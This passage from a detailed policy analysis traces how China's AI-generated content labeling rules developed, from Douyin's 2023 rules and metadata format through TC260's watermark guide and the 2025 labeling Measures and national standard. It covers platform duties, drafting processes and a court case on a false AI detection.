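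According to Merits & Tree's summary, the specification addresses publishers rather than the makers of AI tools. But few people can edit a video file's metadata on a phone, so in practice the generator or editing software would have to add the entry. The metadata half of the specification was therefore probably meant for software companies, whatever its formal scope.

### A format without many users

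Feng wrote in May 2024 that the standard had "yet to reach industry-wide adoption". Some companies may have been using the format by then, but it is unclear which, if any. Feng also reports that Douyin was still developing technology to automatically label AI content reposted from other platforms. This probably matters more, because until Douyin had a working system for outside files, a rival's work to add the metadata would have had little effect on the app.

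ByteDance itself did not settle on one format. In May 2024 TikTok began reading Content Credentials, the metadata system of the industry group C2PA, in files made with other companies' tools (*Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy*, 2024). A person familiar with the matter told Feng that this work was separate from Douyin's, and that Douyin might not use the same tool because the two apps serve different markets. A Chinese AI company that wanted both apps to recognize its files could therefore have had to support two formats.

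In May 2023, Merits & Tree commented on Microsoft's plan to mark AI images with C2PA metadata. The firm wrote that such a mark identifies content only if the maker of the generating tool has adopted the format, and it called for unified or compatible specifications. Douyin's format also depended on toolmakers adopting it, and it had little time to become established before TC260 published its first labeling guide in August 2023. Companies choosing a format after that also had an official document to consider. This may have discouraged them from adopting Douyin's format, but that is a guess.

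Douyin did not mention the 2023 specification in its notice of 31 August 2026 on its labeling work. The notice describes a function that reads and writes AI metadata, and refers to the 2025 Measures, Douyin's notice of September 2025 and its label rules of May 2026. The national format had most likely replaced Douyin's own by then, though a company reporting on its compliance with the Measures would have had little reason to mention an older private format anyway.

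### Labeling on other platforms, 2023 to August 2025

Visible labels spread more easily than the metadata format. On 9 May 2023, Global Times reported that Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app often compared to Instagram, was already labeling images and posters it suspected of being AI-generated and advising users to distinguish real pictures from computer-made ones. The report gives no starting date, so Xiaohongshu may have started before Douyin. Xiaohongshu itself judged which content to label, whereas Douyin's rule began with the user's declaration.

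On 14 September 2023, the video site Bilibili told creators that they would have to tag AI-generated content from 20 September. Sixth Tone's *AI Content Rising, China's Bilibili Rolls Out New Labeling System* reports that the aim was to avoid misunderstandings among viewers. TechNode's *Bilibili requires users to tag AI-generated content* (2023) lists six other tags, including "risky behavior", "rational consumption" and "personal opinion". A video could have only one tag at the time, so Bilibili told creators to choose the AI tag whenever several applied. If a video of a dangerous stunt used AI, it would therefore have carried the AI tag instead of the "risky behavior" tag.

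TechNode writes that Douyin had introduced similar rules "several days" before Bilibili. That can't refer to the May rules, so either Douyin issued another notice in September or the article's timing is wrong. Either way, the state had acted before Bilibili did. The Interim Measures for generative AI had taken effect on 15 August, and TC260 had published its guide less than three weeks before Bilibili's notice.

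Weibo, a microblogging site, announced new labeling tools on 29 August 2025, three days before the 2025 Measures took effect, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Given the timing, it was almost certainly preparing to comply. WeChat posted its notice on 1 September, the day the Measures took effect. It is unclear whether WeChat had a labeling rule before then, or when Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video, adopted its first one.

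Xiaohongshu's practice and Bilibili's tag both worked without a shared file format. A platform can add a tag to its upload page on its own, but a metadata standard is useful only if competitors adopt it too. This may largely explain why Douyin's platform rules were more successful than its metadata specification.

### The notice of March 2024

On 27 March 2024 Douyin issued another notice, on AI-generated virtual humans. Global Times' *China's Douyin bans AI generated content to spread misinformation, rumors* (2024) lists its five points: label AI content, take responsibility for the consequences, register virtual humans and verify their users, don't infringe others' rights, and don't spread falsehoods. All five had been in the rules of May 2023, though experts in the article welcomed the notice as timely.

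The new part of the crackdown was the kind of video it targeted. Yicai Global's *Chinese TikTok cracks down on inappropriate AI content* describes these videos. Some featured virtual foreigners who said they wanted to live in China and marry a Chinese citizen. Others used emotional talk or love songs to draw viewers into private chats that could end in fraud. In others, virtual experts gave self-help and financial tips to sell courses. Douyin said it would use technology to find offending videos, remove the accounts' followers and ban the accounts.

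Removing followers is an apt penalty because these accounts were built to sell to their followers. It also partly addressed a doubt raised by Pan Helin, a digital economy researcher at Zhejiang University, who told Global Times in May 2023 that it remained to be seen how Douyin would punish violators. But Douyin was now repeating its labeling and registration rules more than ten months after first issuing them, which suggests that many accounts had ignored them.

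Improper use of AI-generated content remained a problem in 2024. Douyin's governance report for that year listed it among the subjects that drew the most user feedback, alongside faked scenes and shameless attention-seeking, according to Huanqiu's *抖音发布2024治理报告* (2025). Douyin also reported a 63 percent fall in views of "improper speech", but that category is broader, so the figure can't be used to measure whether AI labels worked.

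### What Douyin stood to gain

The law firm Merits & Tree thought the May 2023 rules would likely reduce Douyin's indirect liability for what users post. In the firm's view, the rules showed Douyin complying with the law and taking steps to prevent infringement, which would help it argue that it had met its duty of care. Douyin did not give this as a reason for the rules.

A case in the same newsletter shows the limits of a clause that makes users responsible. A short-video blogger sued the operator of a face-swapping tool inside WeChat in a Nanjing court. The tool offered the blogger's clip as a template, letting customers put another face on the blogger's body. The operator argued that users had uploaded the templates and that it only provided the tool. The court still held it liable, finding that people could recognize the blogger from the clothes, movements and setting even after the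 face had changed. The operator supplied templates as part of its product, which is harder to defend than hosting a feed, but the case shows why Douyin would want a record of preventive measures as well as a rule that holds uploaders responsible.

The evidence on moderation is more direct. When Douyin announced the rules, it said that AI-generated content was "difficult to identify" and brought problems of false information and infringement. Creators' declarations give the platform information it would otherwise need detectors or staff to find. The 2024 governance report contains a close parallel in the compulsory tags for acted scenes, which Huanqiu describes as one of Douyin's responses to the difficulty of verifying false content. Douyin did not publish any savings figures, so it is an inference that declarations lowered its costs. They help least with people who intend to deceive, whose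 content is the hardest to moderate.

In March 2023, two months before Douyin, TikTok introduced a rule asking for labels on realistic AI content. TikTok does not operate in mainland China, so the Chinese duty to label can't easily explain that decision, and a video platform evidently has its own reasons to want such labels. Douyin had both those reasons and legal ones, and the public statements don't show how much each mattered.

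The most speculative gain for Douyin is influence over a future standard. It publicly asked for a common format on 9 May 2023 and offered its own on 11 May. If others had adopted that format, Douyin would have received files in a form its engineers already knew, while competitors would have had to adapt. The timing also invites suspicion, because public comment on the CAC's draft rules for generative AI closed on 10 May. Yu Yang of Tsinghua University said at the time that measures like Douyin's could help regulators write better rules, since platforms are closer to the problems. Neither his comment nor the timing is evidence that Douyin submitted its format to the CAC.

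## How the standards committee wrote the labeling method

In its first labeling guide, from August 2023, TC260 asked for hidden watermarks in generated images, video and audio. The mandatory standard of 2025 took longer to publish and left these watermarks optional.

### The committee and its guides

The Standardization Administration of China supervises TC260, and the CAC coordinates its work. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the committee's secretariat. Specialized working groups do most of the drafting. Companies, universities and institutes apply to join a working group, where they can comment on early drafts and offer staff to help write them. Membership in a working group is therefore weak evidence that a company wrote any particular text.

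Lists of drafters show more clearly who writes the documents. TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI application security lists CESI first, followed by state research institutes, two large state banks and a technical center of the CAC's party office. Six technology companies come last: Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. The regulator's technical staff and the platforms' staff shared the drafting.

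The process for issuing a practice guide is short. According to the preface of that draft, the secretariat organizes the writing and issues the guide itself. The consultation on a guide to metadata in video files ended on 6 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods* (2025). MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reported that by 29 August the committee had issued six guides on hidden labels and detection, including the one on video.

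### From proposal to mandatory standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has had detailed rules on making mandatory national standards since June 2020. Under these rules, a central government department proposes each standard after consulting other departments and studying the needs of companies, consumers and researchers. Companies and citizens can also suggest standards, but a department has to take them on.

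The proposal must include a first draft of the standard and name the agency that will enforce it, along with the existing law that lets the agency punish violations. For labeling, that law had to be an older text such as the deep synthesis provisions, because the 2025 Measures cannot create penalties.

The Standardization Administration then posts the proposal for public comment, normally for at least 30 days. If it approves the project, it sets a deadline and puts a department in charge of the drafting. Article 18 lets that department hand the work to a technical committee. This would explain why Loeb & Loeb credits TC260 with finalizing the labeling standard, while the standard's foreword names only the CAC's party office.

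Under Article 19, every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must be compulsory and verifiable. The drafters therefore cannot include ambitious requirements that companies need only meet as far as they can, as they could in a practice guide.

The drafters write explanatory notes to accompany the standard. In them, they list the drafters and their employers, give the reasons for the main requirements, compare these with foreign and international rules, and explain how they settled major disagreements. The department publishes the notes with the draft and normally takes comments for at least 60 days, or at least 30 in an emergency. It consults the public again if there is a major change to the technical requirements.

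Experts then review the revised text at a meeting and sign the minutes. Nobody who helped draft the standard may take part in the technical review. The department sends the result to the Standardization Administration with a table of the comments and how it dealt with them. Approval should normally take no more than two months. The full text must be free to read online within 20 days of publication.

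### Seventeen days in August 2023

Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) reports that the draft guide was open for comment from 8 to 11 August 2023. The committee was probably hurrying because the Interim Measures for generative AI, which did not specify a label format, took effect on 15 August. The final guide was issued on 25 August, ten days after the measures took effect. *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Practice Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (Mok, 2023) lists the committee's secretariat as the issuer, which is consistent with a quick process.

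According to Inside Privacy (2023), the final guide covers text, images, audio and video from any company that offers generative AI services, including through a programming interface. A service that displays AI output should either keep a notice such as "Generated by AI" on the screen, below the output or the input box, or spread faint text evenly across the background. The guide gives 90 percent transparency as an example of text that is readable but unobtrusive.

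For pictures and video, the notice goes inside the frame, preferably in a corner. It should fill at least 0.3 percent of the frame or be at least 20 pixels high. On a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.3 percent is about 6,200 pixels, or a strip 20 pixels high and 310 wide. Text 20 pixels high would also pass on a 4K frame, where it takes up less than one percent of the height. The 2025 standard deals with this by tying the height of the text to the picture's shortest side.

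Akin Gump found both thresholds in the draft of 8 August, so the consultation did not change them.

The guide also covers services that switch from a human to an AI. When users may not notice the switch, as in customer support, the service should tell them in text or speech that AI is now providing it.

The most demanding part of the guide called for a hidden watermark in every generated image, video and audio file. The watermark had to contain at least the service provider's name, and the provider had to have an interface or tool that could extract the watermark. For images, the guide allowed two types of method. Spatial methods change the pixel values directly. Transform methods convert the picture into a set of frequencies, much as JPEG compression does, and hide the watermark there.

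The watermark also had to survive some cutting:

- In an original generated image, any area that covers more than half the picture and measures at least 384 by 384 pixels must contain the whole watermark.
- In an original video, any continuous stretch of 5 seconds must contain it.
- In original audio, any continuous stretch of 10 seconds must contain it.

If a user generates a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and crops it to 1,024 by 600, about 59 percent of the picture remains, and the provider's tool should still find the watermark. The guide does not guarantee this for a 300 by 300 pixel crop of a single face. The conditions also apply to original output, so a watermark could meet all of them and still disappear when a platform compresses the video or someone films the screen.

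The guide's metadata entry was much simpler. It started with the keyword "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, and had three fields: ServiceProvider, Time and ContentID. A platform that received the file could read who had made it and when. The provider could presumably use the ContentID to find the item in its own records. The entry had no field for the platform that distributed the content, and no way to record that a file was only suspected to be AI-generated.

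The metadata entry had a practical advantage over the watermark because every company would write the same three fields, so one piece of software could read every company's entry. The guide specified what watermarks had to withstand, but each company was to have its own tool for extracting them, so a platform receiving files from twenty generators might have needed twenty tools.

### How watermarks became optional

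On 14 September 2024 the CAC published drafts of the labeling Measures and the mandatory standard (Conventus Law, 2024). Like the final texts, the draft Measures made only the metadata label compulsory. The drafters had already been persuaded to drop the 2023 requirement when the public consultation began.

The fullest official explanation came later, in an article of 2 February 2026 by Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau. It appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu accepts that watermarks are robust but repeats the CAC's point that they are technically difficult, especially for small and medium-sized platforms. After wide consultation, the drafters settled on visible labels plus metadata, which he rates as moderately difficult. They also reserved fields in the metadata where a company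 can add its own protection against tampering.

This explanation is plausible, and the rules for mandatory standards support it. Putting the 2023 watermark conditions into a mandatory standard would have bound every generation service in the country, however small. Leaving them out sacrificed some durability, though, because TC260 had already described by 2023 how to make watermarks work on cropped pictures and short clips.

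Yu gives cost as the reason for two other choices. The hidden label records only the most recent platform a file has passed through. Listing every platform would make tracing easier, but it would make files more expensive to send, store and process. The drafters also decided not to make platforms detect unlabeled AI content, because many lack the ability. Platforms rely on users' declarations and on any traces of AI generation they find.

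Companies can label text with a small raised "AI", which Yu compares to the "TM" beside a trademark and the "CCC" mark on products that have passed China's compulsory certification. For audio, they can replace the spoken notice with a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code, which suits clips too short for a sentence. The drafts of September 2024 already allowed symbols for text and rhythms for audio.

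Yu's article is not a neutral history. He dates the first labeling requirement for the distribution of AI content to the 2021 algorithm recommendation provisions, leaving out the 2019 audio and video provisions. He also doesn't mention TC260's 2023 guide or Douyin's specification. The reasons he gives for the technical choices are still useful because he acknowledges the trade-offs.

### The consultation and the final texts

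China Daily (2024) reported that the draft Measures aimed to protect national security and the public interest. According to Conventus Law, state television had that month covered criminals who used face-swapping to forge indecent photographs and blackmail people. The firm also noted that regulators were already examining labels closely when companies registered algorithms or went through security assessments. Companies may therefore have had good reason to follow the 2023 guide, even though it was not binding.

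Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* describes the draft standard as the supporting and implementing rule for the Measures. The public had until 14 October to comment on the Measures and until 13 November to comment on the standard. The standard's comment period was exactly 60 days, the normal minimum, so the CAC did not use the emergency procedure.

Market regulators and the Standardization Administration issued the standard on 28 February 2025, 107 days after comments closed. If approval took the full two months, the drafters had less than seven weeks to revise the text and hold the expert review. That is fast for TC260. SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), a recommended standard on labeling AI training data, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, was open for comment in April 2024 and wasn't finished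 until April 2025. Geopolitechs says detailed technical documents were issued with the Measures because companies were frustrated with vague regulations.

The number of comments the CAC received is unclear. Yu gives no figure and does not link any change to a particular comment. Comparing the texts shows what changed, but not who asked for it. In the table, the final wording comes from the Chinese text of the 2025 Measures and, for the later articles, from a copy published by Zhejiang A&F University.

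| Point | Drafts, September 2024 | Final texts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the Measures | CAC | CAC and three other agencies |
| Definition of AI content | Text, images, audio and video | The same, plus virtual scenes |
| Organizations that do not serve the public | Express exemption | Article 2 refers to three earlier sets of rules instead |
| App stores | Check whether services offer the required labeling functions | Ask whether an app generates AI content, then check its labeling materials |
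| Copies without a visible label | Keep logs for at least six months | The same, but the logs must include who received the copy |
| Content of the hidden label | Five elements | The same five elements |

Most of these changes are small. The draft already required a label on the opening screen of a virtual scene, so the new definition mainly made the text consistent. The missing exemption matters little because the Interim Measures still exempt organizations that do not offer generative AI to the public. App stores have a more manageable job because they can ask developers for a statement and check documents, whereas the draft could have required them to test the labels in each app.

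The change to the logs has a greater practical effect. A film studio, for example, may want generated footage without a text label in the corner. The provider can supply it after making the studio responsible for labeling, but must now be able to tell the authorities who received it.

Adding three agencies meant that more local offices would carry out the Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with a notice giving this task to local internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting offices.

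The standard seems to have changed even less between the draft and the final version. Conventus Law found that the draft's text label had the same two parts, a reference to AI and a reference to generation or synthesis. The draft's hidden label also had three levels of certainty, for confirmed, possible and suspected AI output. A major technical change would have required another consultation, and there is no sign of one. The CAC had evidently settled the main design by September 2024.

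Conventus Law read the draft Measures as probably leaving the visible label optional for non-human sounds and for images without faces. However, an appendix to the final standard lists text-to-image, music and text-to-video services among typical cases for a visible label, where they may confuse the public. The appendix is only for information, so it can't create a duty, but it gives companies relying on the narrower reading a reason to reconsider.

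### Who drafted the texts

The foreword of GB 45438-2025, SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), names no company, institute or individual. Article 19 of the rules on mandatory standards requires the foreword to name the department in charge and forbids it to identify the drafters. The lack of company names therefore doesn't show that the state wrote the standard alone.

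The drafters' names should still be public, because the drafting notes must include them and Article 40 lets anyone look them up on the national standards platform once a standard is published. But neither Geopolitechs, in its full translation, nor Yu identifies a drafting company, and the drafters of GB 45438-2025 remain unconfirmed. The notes would also be the best place to learn whether the drafters studied Douyin's format or C2PA, since the notes must include the basis for the main requirements and a comparison with foreign and international standards.

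Yu writes that experts and platform companies were "deeply involved" in drafting and validation, and that several leading platforms took part extensively in trials of the system. He doesn't name the companies involved. He mentions Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo only as platforms that have added labels since the rules took effect. A platform could also get a field renamed or a requirement dropped during a trial without having had any say in the original design.

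Recommended standards give more information about who drafted them. SAMR (2025) lists Kuaishou and the search company Baidu among the drafters of GB/T 45674-2025, the finished standard on labeling training data, together with CESI and the national computer emergency response center. Another TC260 text, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists CESI, the same response center, Zhejiang University and two research laboratories. TC260 lets large platforms help write AI standards, but neither list is evidence of who drafted the labeling standard, because the committee puts together a team for each project.

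It is equally unclear who wrote the 2023 guide. Mok names the secretariat as issuer, while Inside Privacy and Akin Gump credit TC260 as a whole. Practice guides can name their drafters in the preface, as the January 2026 draft does, so the Chinese original may well include a list. Without that list, the only evidence connecting Douyin to the guide is that the guide and Douyin's document came out three months apart and both use watermarks and metadata.

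### A labeling standard that companies helped to write

One later labeling document does name companies as drafters. The China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry published *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (T/CFEII 0024-2025) on 25 August 2025, a week before the national rules took effect. It lists 19 drafting organizations, including Kuaishou, Huawei Cloud, the speech technology company iFlytek and the ride-hailing company Didi, but not ByteDance. The list also includes a power-grid company, the appliance maker Midea and two organizations from the coal industry.

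The companies worked on the standard with a research institute of the industry ministry, which is listed first, and a certification company, which is listed second. The standard is also meant for outside bodies that assess how well companies manage their labels, so a certifier could gain business from it. Two of the 47 people credited in the standard have the same names as drafters of TC260's January 2026 guide. If they are the same people, some specialists who write association standards also work on official ones.

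The introduction to this federation standard cites the government's 2025 Measures and the national standard, GB 45438-2025, as its basis. Most of its definitions come from the national standard, which also governs how the label looks. The federation standard covers the organization that does the labeling: its staff, written procedures, quality checks, security and handling of a label from design to retirement. It groups these topics into five areas with 20 items in all.

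An example in the appendix turns the requirements into a score out of 100. For each item, an assessor gives one point for every clause a company meets, half a point for partial compliance and nothing for failure, leaving out clauses that don't apply. If a company meets four of six applicable clauses, partly meets one and fails one, the item scores 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. The assessor averages the item scores within each area, then averages the five area scores, weighting them equally unless there is a reason to give some more weight.

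The federation asks for more than the state does in a few places. GB 45438-2025 covers services offered to the public, while the federation's definition also includes services for other organizations. The federation's standard also requires companies to be able to respond when a file changes format and its label does not fully survive, for instance by repairing the label or recording the failure. They must also be able to back up labels and record the chain through which content has passed. Yu said the national hidden label left out a full chain because of the cost to platforms. The federation's drafters, who included Kuaishou, put chain records in their standard, which is voluntary.

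## Who must label what under the 2025 Measures

Under Article 2, the 2025 Measures apply to internet services already covered by the algorithm recommendation provisions, the deep synthesis provisions or the Interim Measures for generative AI. They therefore cover many companies that don't generate AI content themselves. The law firm Han Kun's guide to Chinese AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lists news feeds, short-video recommendation, search ranking and online shopping among the services under the algorithm provisions.

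Zou Xiaoxiang (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, divides the labeling duties among four parties. The generation service labels content at the source, the app store checks the service before listing it, the distribution platform checks each upload, and the user declares any AI-generated content they post. If the state has separate labeling rules for a field such as news or film, those rules apply instead, according to the CAC's published answers.

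### Generation services: Articles 4 and 5

Article 4 is about the explicit label. It applies only to services listed in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, so the test is still whether the output may confuse the public. The article adds positions for each medium:

- **Text:** words or a symbol at the start, end or middle, or a notice on the screen around the text.
- **Audio:** a spoken notice or a rhythm at the start, end or middle, or a notice on the screen.
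- **Images:** a notice in a suitable place on the picture.
- **Video:** a notice on the opening frame and around the player, with further notices in the middle or at the end if the company wants them.
- **Virtual scenes:** a notice on the opening frame, with others later if the company wants them.

The English version in Geopolitechs presents the opening frame and the area around the player as alternative places for the label, but the Chinese text joins them with "and". The national standard specifies label sizes and durations.

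For text and audio, a company can put the notice on its own screen and leave the content itself unlabeled. But the last paragraph of Article 4 requires a compliant explicit label in any file that users download, copy or export. Read literally, this rule would require even the "copy" button under a chatbot's answer to add a label to the copied text.

Article 5 covers the implicit label, which goes in the file's metadata. This label is required whether or not the content might confuse the public, because Article 5 is based on Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions. The label must state that the content is AI-generated and give the provider's name or code and a number for the item. TC260 published the rules for the codes on 14 March 2025, the day the Measures came out, according to a CAC statement carried by zgm.cn (2025).

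Generation services must also describe their labels in the user agreement and prompt users to read that part (Article 8). They must submit labeling materials when they register an algorithm or go through a security assessment (Article 12).

### App stores and users: Articles 7 and 10

Article 7 requires an app store reviewing a new app to ask the developer whether the app generates AI content and, if it does, to check the developer's labeling materials. Zou describes this as keeping non-compliant apps out, which is stronger than the wording of Article 7. The power to keep them out comes from Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions, which requires stores to refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that break state rules. A generator that runs only on a website does not go through this check.

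Article 10 requires anyone who posts AI content on a distribution platform to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. It makes no exception for content that is obviously artificial or for users who post without payment.

### The platform's test: Article 6

Article 6 requires a distribution platform to offer a labeling function and remind users to declare AI content. The platform must also sort uploads by the evidence that they are AI-generated, checking the metadata first, then the user's declaration, and finally anything it has detected itself.

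| What the platform finds | What its notice must tell viewers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly marks the file as AI content | The content is AI-generated | Article 6(1) |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated | Article 6(2) |
| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | Article 6(3) |
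| None of these | No notice required | |

In all three cases, the platform must put a conspicuous notice next to the post. It must also add its own entry to the file's metadata, giving the content's AI status, the platform's name or code, and an item number.

That entry makes the file hard to classify under Article 6 when it moves to another platform. Suppose one platform marks a clip as suspected AI content, and someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere. The new platform finds an implicit label, so the second and third cases do not fit. But the label does not clearly mark the clip as AI content, so the first case does not fit either. The sensible solution would be to mark the clip as "suspected" again, though Article 6 does not provide for this.

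### One video, two companies

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video celebrating his "new Maybach", and old friends phoned to ask for loans. He actually owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Wang as saying that nobody would have believed the video a month later, when the Measures were in force.

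Suppose Wang makes the same clip today with Company A's generator, trims it in an ordinary editing app and posts it on Company B's platform.

1. **Generation.** The car looks real and could easily mislead people, so Company A must add an explicit label. It must also write an implicit label into the metadata, with its name or code and a number for the clip.
2. **Download.** Company A must make sure the explicit label is in the file Wang downloads. A notice on its website is no longer enough.
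3. **Editing.** Wang may trim the clip but may not maliciously remove either label. An app that only cuts and joins footage has no labeling duty under the Measures. If Wang uses an AI effect in the app, the company behind it becomes a generation service and has its own duties under Articles 4 and 5.
4. **Posting.** Company B must remind Wang to declare AI content, and Wang must declare it with Company B's labeling function.
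5. **Checking.** Company B reads the metadata, finds Company A's label and tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. It must do this even if Wang declared nothing.
6. **Recording.** Company B adds its own name or code and its number for the post to the metadata.

If the editing app drops the metadata when it saves the trimmed clip, Wang may not notice, and the Measures do not require the app to preserve the metadata. Company B then finds no implicit label, so how the clip is labeled depends on Wang.

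Even if Wang, who made the clip, declares it AI-generated, viewers learn only that it "may" be. The CAC does not explain the weaker wording in its answers. Perhaps the drafters were thinking of people who would discredit genuine footage by declaring it AI-generated, since a platform can't easily check a declaration.

If Wang declares nothing, Company B may still spot Company A's text on the opening frame, and it must then mark the clip as suspected AI content. But trimming the start of the video would remove that frame. If Company B then found no other traces, the clip would appear without a notice. Wang would have broken Article 10, but Company A would have met its obligations. Company B probably would have too, because Article 6 specifies how platforms must treat what they detect but sets no standard for how hard they must look.

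Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Geopolitechs that the drafters had given considerable attention to what platforms should do about uploads that should have labels but lack them. The resulting rules are lenient toward platforms. Wang is confident that viewers would have recognized his clip, but that depends on either his honesty or an intact file.

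### Lightly edited work

The first row of the platform's test can require the same notice for work edited slightly with AI as for work generated entirely by AI. Suppose a photographer uses an AI tool to remove noise from a genuine picture. The toolmaker could skip the explicit label, but a cautious one would still write the implicit label because Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions also covers edited content. When the picture reaches a platform, Article 6(1) requires a conspicuous public notice, with no exception for harmless edits.

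A toolmaker could dispute this reading by pointing to Article 3 of the Measures, which defines AI content as information that people "generate" or "synthesize" with AI and leaves out the word "edit". On that argument, a cleaned-up photograph is neither generated nor synthesized, so it needs no implicit label under the Measures. The CAC's answers do not settle the point. In them, the CAC links explicit labels to the risk of confusion, but only when discussing the companies that generate content.

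The three notices don't help here because they show how certain the platform is that AI was involved, not how much the AI did. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (2026), by a law school team at Renmin University, recommends that disclosure cover how someone used AI as well as whether they used it. This would suit the photographer, but it would require more information from every user and toolmaker, and the CAC chose metadata labels partly to keep costs low.

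### False detections

A platform that relies on its own detector will sometimes wrongly accuse people. The Renmin team reports that detectors can flag human writing whose style resembles a model's, and can miss AI text that a person has revised. The team concludes that detection results are not yet certain enough for a court to accept as a legal finding. Human reviewers may not be much better. In one experiment the team cites, people correctly told AI images from real ones about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

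A Beijing Internet Court case shows how a platform's attempt to identify unlabeled AI content can go wrong. The court included it in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases involving AI published nine days after the Measures took effect. A user surnamed Tang had posted just over 200 characters of advice on holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform decided that the text contained unlabeled AI content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang said no AI had been involved, and sued after an appeal to the platform failed.

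The court accepted that the platform could check for AI content, because its announcement on labels was part of its contract with users. Normally, the court reasoned, a user in Tang's position should offer some initial evidence of human work, such as drafts or source files. But nobody keeps drafts of a short post written on the spot. The platform controlled the detector and judged the result, so it had to explain its decision. It produced only the registration details of its algorithm, and the court could not tell whether these were relevant to the dispute. The platform's human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unconvincing. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

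The ruling rests on contract law, but it matters for Article 6(3) because the article does not mention appeals or compensation. Article 12 of the deep synthesis provisions requires providers to offer an appeal channel with published time limits. For platforms that offer no AI tools, the Cybersecurity Law imposes a more general duty to handle complaints. Neither text specifies what evidence a platform needs before it labels something as suspected AI content. The Renmin team wants a formal right to contest a label, with the courts deciding unresolved disputes and the platform paying damages if at fault.

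The word "suspected" in the Measures offers partial protection, since it lets a platform warn viewers without claiming to know that content is AI-generated. Tang's platform did much more than post a notice. Article 6(3) does not require platforms to hide suspected content or punish the person who posted it, so a platform that does either is relying on its own rules and must be able to defend them.

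### Output without an explicit label: Article 9

Under Article 9, a user such as a film studio can ask for content without an explicit label, and the service may supply it on two conditions. The user agreement must make clear that the user is responsible for labeling the content and for how they use it. The service must also keep logs for at least six months, including information on who received the content. AGORA's English text omits the recipient requirement, which makes the exception look more anonymous than it is.

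The service can refuse the request. It doesn't have to ask why the user wants a copy without an explicit label, and Article 9 doesn't require it to check afterwards whether the user added one. The CAC says the exception is meant to serve practical uses and the needs of industry. It adds that the user must still declare and explicitly label the content before publishing it.

Under Article 9, the service must still add an implicit label. If a studio posts footage that has no explicit label but keeps its metadata, the platform will read the implicit label and add a notice anyway. The main risk is that the footage also loses its metadata. It then has neither label, and after six months the service may delete the record of who received it.

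### Tracing the person behind the content

The explicit label warns viewers, while the implicit label also helps the authorities find the source. The CAC lists supervision and tracing among the purposes of labels in its statement on the Measures, and it says in its answers that the Measures should resolve which content is AI-generated, who generated it, and where it came from.

The required label identifies the company and the item but doesn't name the user, whom the company could identify from its records. Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions requires providers to verify users' real identities, by phone number or identity card for instance, before letting them publish, and Article 16 requires providers to keep logs. If police found an AI-generated satire of a local official, they could read the provider's code and the content number from the file and ask the provider whose account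 had made it. The same steps would help them trace a fraudulent video of a company director asking for a bank transfer.

Article 12 of the Measures also requires services to share more labeling information to help prevent and fight crime. The AGORA translation garbles this sentence, making the purpose seem to be to stop people from assisting criminals. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation (2026), separately requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies in criminal investigations.

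People who want to speak anonymously may worry that labels meant to expose fakes also make lawful speech easier to trace. The CAC does not discuss this concern in its answers. It justifies tracing by citing the spread of false information and the misuse of AI, and treats a traceable source as part of trustworthy AI. The drafters limited tracing in one way, by recording only the latest platform in the metadata, but the CAC's Yu Yonghe said they did this to save costs. Real-name rules and logs already made it possible to identify users before the Measures, but the labels make it quicker to connect a file found in circulation with the right company and record.

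### The ban on removing and forging labels

The second paragraph of Article 10 bans everyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels. It also bans giving others tools or services to do so and harming other people's lawful rights through improper labeling.

Article 18 of the deep synthesis provisions already banned deleting, altering and hiding labels, but not forging them. Forgery matters more now that platforms have to act on metadata. Anyone who wrote an AI label into the metadata of a genuine protest photograph could cause a platform to announce that it was AI-generated. An anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs said that how well the Measures work could depend partly on resistance to tampering. Companies may use the reserved metadata fields to protect against tampering but don't have to, so for many files the ban may be the only protection.

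The word "maliciously" is also new. It protects people like Wang, whose editing app dropped the metadata without his knowledge, and probably platforms that lose metadata when they compress a video. But the Measures do not define malice. The older ban in the deep synthesis provisions does not mention intent, and the new word can't narrow that ban because those provisions rank above the Measures.

### Penalties: Article 13 and the Cybersecurity Law

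Article 13 requires the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under existing laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules, and sets no penalties of its own. Of the three departmental rules the Measures are based on, only the algorithm recommendation provisions set their own fine, of up to 100,000 yuan.

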